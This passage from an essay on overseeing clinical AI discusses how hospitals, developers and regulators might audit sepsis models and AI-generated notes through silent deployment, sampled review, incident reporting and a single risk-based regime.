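One objection is that nobody can say in advance which wording is harmless. Changing "local recurrence unlikely" to "possible local recurrence" alters only a word or two but could lead to a biopsy. A hospital could respond by treating words that express doubt or denial as part of the diagnosis, and by adding to the list whenever an audit finds a dangerous error outside it. But every addition makes review take longer, and a list that covered everything would not help reviewers prioritize. The method also suits notes and summaries better than treatment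 advice, because most severe errors in the test of 4,249 possible actions were steps that the advice left out.

A fair test would plant equally severe errors inside and outside the listed fields, include omissions, and report the results separately. A test with only wrong doses would make targeted checking look far better than it is. Researchers would also have to time the reviewers and grade the remaining errors by severity, since 22 missed allergies could be worse than 40 less serious mistakes.

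### Moving assurance to the institution

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians and urges policymakers to reduce their role. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests how to divide the work. Developers would define the intended use, document the limitations and validate updates. Health care organizations would handle local evaluation, training, monitoring and incident response. Clinicians would still interpret the output for their own patients, but they would not have to notice that an update had made the software worse, which they can hardly do from single cases.

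*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence a hospital can collect at each stage and covers predictive and generative systems separately. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model, co-wrote it.

The proposals begin with silent deployment, in which the software runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. For a sepsis model, the hospital compares the predictions with what happened to the patients and counts the alerts its staff would have received. For a scribe or a summarizing tool, reviewers compare the text with a reference or score it against structured criteria, and look for important facts it omits. If the results are poor, the hospital can change the sepsis model's threshold or the scribe's prompt, or decide not to launch the tool.

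A predictive model's accuracy becomes hard to measure once clinicians act on its output. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without help. If nurses prevent 15 of these cases, only 15% of the flagged patients deteriorate instead of 30%, and the model appears less accurate because its warnings helped. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomized trials where possible, or other methods that can separate the effect of the intervention from a real decline in the model's accuracy.

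Auditors who keep the draft note and the recording can still count the draft's errors after a doctor corrects it. Counting the doctor's edits would take less work but, as with the scribe notes, would not show whether she had checked the draft. Poursoltan and colleagues also cite a study in which an LLM and human staff extracted measures of hospital quality from records. When the two disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time, so a hospital that counted every disagreement as an LLM error would have overstated the LLM's error rate.

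After launch, the institution would regularly sample outputs for structured review. In their scribe pilot, Taylor and colleagues tried to develop a way for hospitals to do this on a large scale. But the physicians rated their own drafts from memory, so finding what the physicians missed would require other reviewers with access to the recordings.

Checking a sample of notes does little for patients whose notes are not in it. If reviewers check 50 of the 1,000 notes in the invented example, they can expect to find at most about five of the 100 critical errors. A sample of that size has only about a 40% chance of including a type of error that affects 1% of notes. Reviewers would need to sample about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

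The institution replies that it samples notes to find errors it can prevent. If 30 of the 100 critical errors in 1,000 notes were examinations that the software invented for telephone visits, and the vendor could stop this, the next 1,000 notes would have 70 critical errors. Clinicians who caught 60% would then miss 28 instead of 40, without reading any more carefully. This works for recurring errors, but catching a rare mistake about one patient still depends on the person who signs the note.

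Incident reports can reveal problems too rare for a small sample to catch. Atiku and colleagues discuss proposals to adapt the system for reporting drug side effects, with standard terms, an assessment of whether the AI caused the problem, and a way to warn other users. They add that each report needs a named recipient with a duty to respond. Reports include only errors that someone noticed, so a month with few reports doesn't prove that the AI is safe.

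Someone must also have the power to switch a tool off. The team that introduced it may be reluctant to do so, especially if the hospital has already counted on the savings. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a review and letting a named person outside that team demand one. It suggests shared regional resources for smaller organizations that lack the staff for all this.

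There is little evidence on what institutions do when something goes wrong. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports on systems that carry out several steps of a task, and found no study that had evaluated accountability or compensation for patients after an AI error. A hospital could begin by planting errors in the notes its auditors sample, to learn how many they find, and by recording the time from the first report of an error to its correction. It would also need to count the minutes staff spend on audits and follow-up, and track the severity of the errors in signed notes.

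Some people would go beyond shared responsibility and let AI act before staff review what it did. Poursoltan and colleagues call this "human on the loop". One example is software that talks to patients and refers selected conversations to a clinician. The hospital then has to measure whether the system refers the right cases and whether staff find errors while they can still correct them. The researchers also mention a program in Utah that allows AI to refill prescriptions. But they don't regard more automation as the natural goal, and they expect that clinicians should keep reviewing outputs first in many applications.

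EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a more radical view from a group that includes the investor Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make decisions worse, because AI alone could outperform physicians who use it. Some tests on written cases support this. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts such results but notes that they don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. EMARKETER also reports that 99% of physicians in one survey wanted to keep the final authority over AI recommendations, but their preference doesn't show which arrangement is safer.

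### One risk-based regime for both kinds of system

The alternative to separate oversight for generative systems is a single regime that asks how much harm a tool could do. Liu and Liu come closest to setting out its principle. They propose that governance of clinical AI become stricter as the clinical consequences grow, as the tool affects more people, as its effects become harder to reverse, and as patients have less real choice about it. They are mainly concerned with whether institutions can justify using AI on the public, and they don't argue specifically that predictive and generative systems belong under the same rules. But their criteria can apply to both:

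| | Sepsis alarm | Generated discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical consequence | A missed case can be fatal | A missing allergy or test result can be fatal |
| Reach | Every patient it monitors | Every patient it summarizes, and their later doctors |
| Reversal | Difficult after a few hours | Difficult once the error is in other records |
| Patient's choice | Very little | Very little if the patient doesn't know about it |

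On these criteria, the two tools deserve about equally strict oversight, despite the difference between a numerical score and a written summary. Regulators who classified tools by technology could easily treat the summary as office software and the alarm as a medical instrument. They would also have trouble classifying mixed products. The Singapore hospital's software detected findings and then assembled them into a report, and the Northwestern team used a report generator to detect collapsed lungs. Under a single regime, regulators could assess what such a product could do to a patient without first deciding which category it belongs to.

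Liu and Liu would use the same criteria to decide how much say patients' representatives have. Representatives would advise on low-impact tools that are easy to avoid. For tools with a high impact or no practical alternative, they would have the formal power to demand reconsideration or pause the deployment. Liu and Liu describe all of this as a proposal that still needs evaluation.

The main objection is that two equally dangerous tools can require very different checks. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains what clinicians need to know about each kind of tool. For image analysis, they need to know the system's measured performance, its known failures and the populations in its training data. For decision support, they need to know which variables the system estimates and on what assumptions. For generative tools, they need to know what the system may have omitted or reworded. If a hospital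 gave the sepsis alarm and the discharge summary the same risk grade and then the same checklist, it might ask for the summary's sensitivity, which is meaningless until someone has defined which errors count.

Defenders of a single regime can accept this and separate two decisions. The risk grade would determine how much evidence the hospital needs, how often it audits and who can stop the tool. The type of output would determine how the auditors work. They would count the cases the alarm missed, and compare the summary with the record, starting from the record to find omissions. This is a good answer, but defenders who adopt it give up the claim that one method of review suits everything. Someone also has to write the separate methods, since a reviewer can't learn from a risk grade alone how to find a missing allergy.

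Hospitals could test whether the grades work by comparing a predictive tool and a generative tool with the same grade. They would give reviewers simulated patients for whom the predictive tool's alarm wrongly stays silent, and summaries from the generative tool with planted errors of similar severity. They would then record how many errors the reviewers caught, how long the reviews took and how severe the missed errors were. If the errors missed in the summaries could regularly cause much more harm than those missed with the alarm, the grade would be leaving out something important, probably how hard the errors are for reviewers to find.
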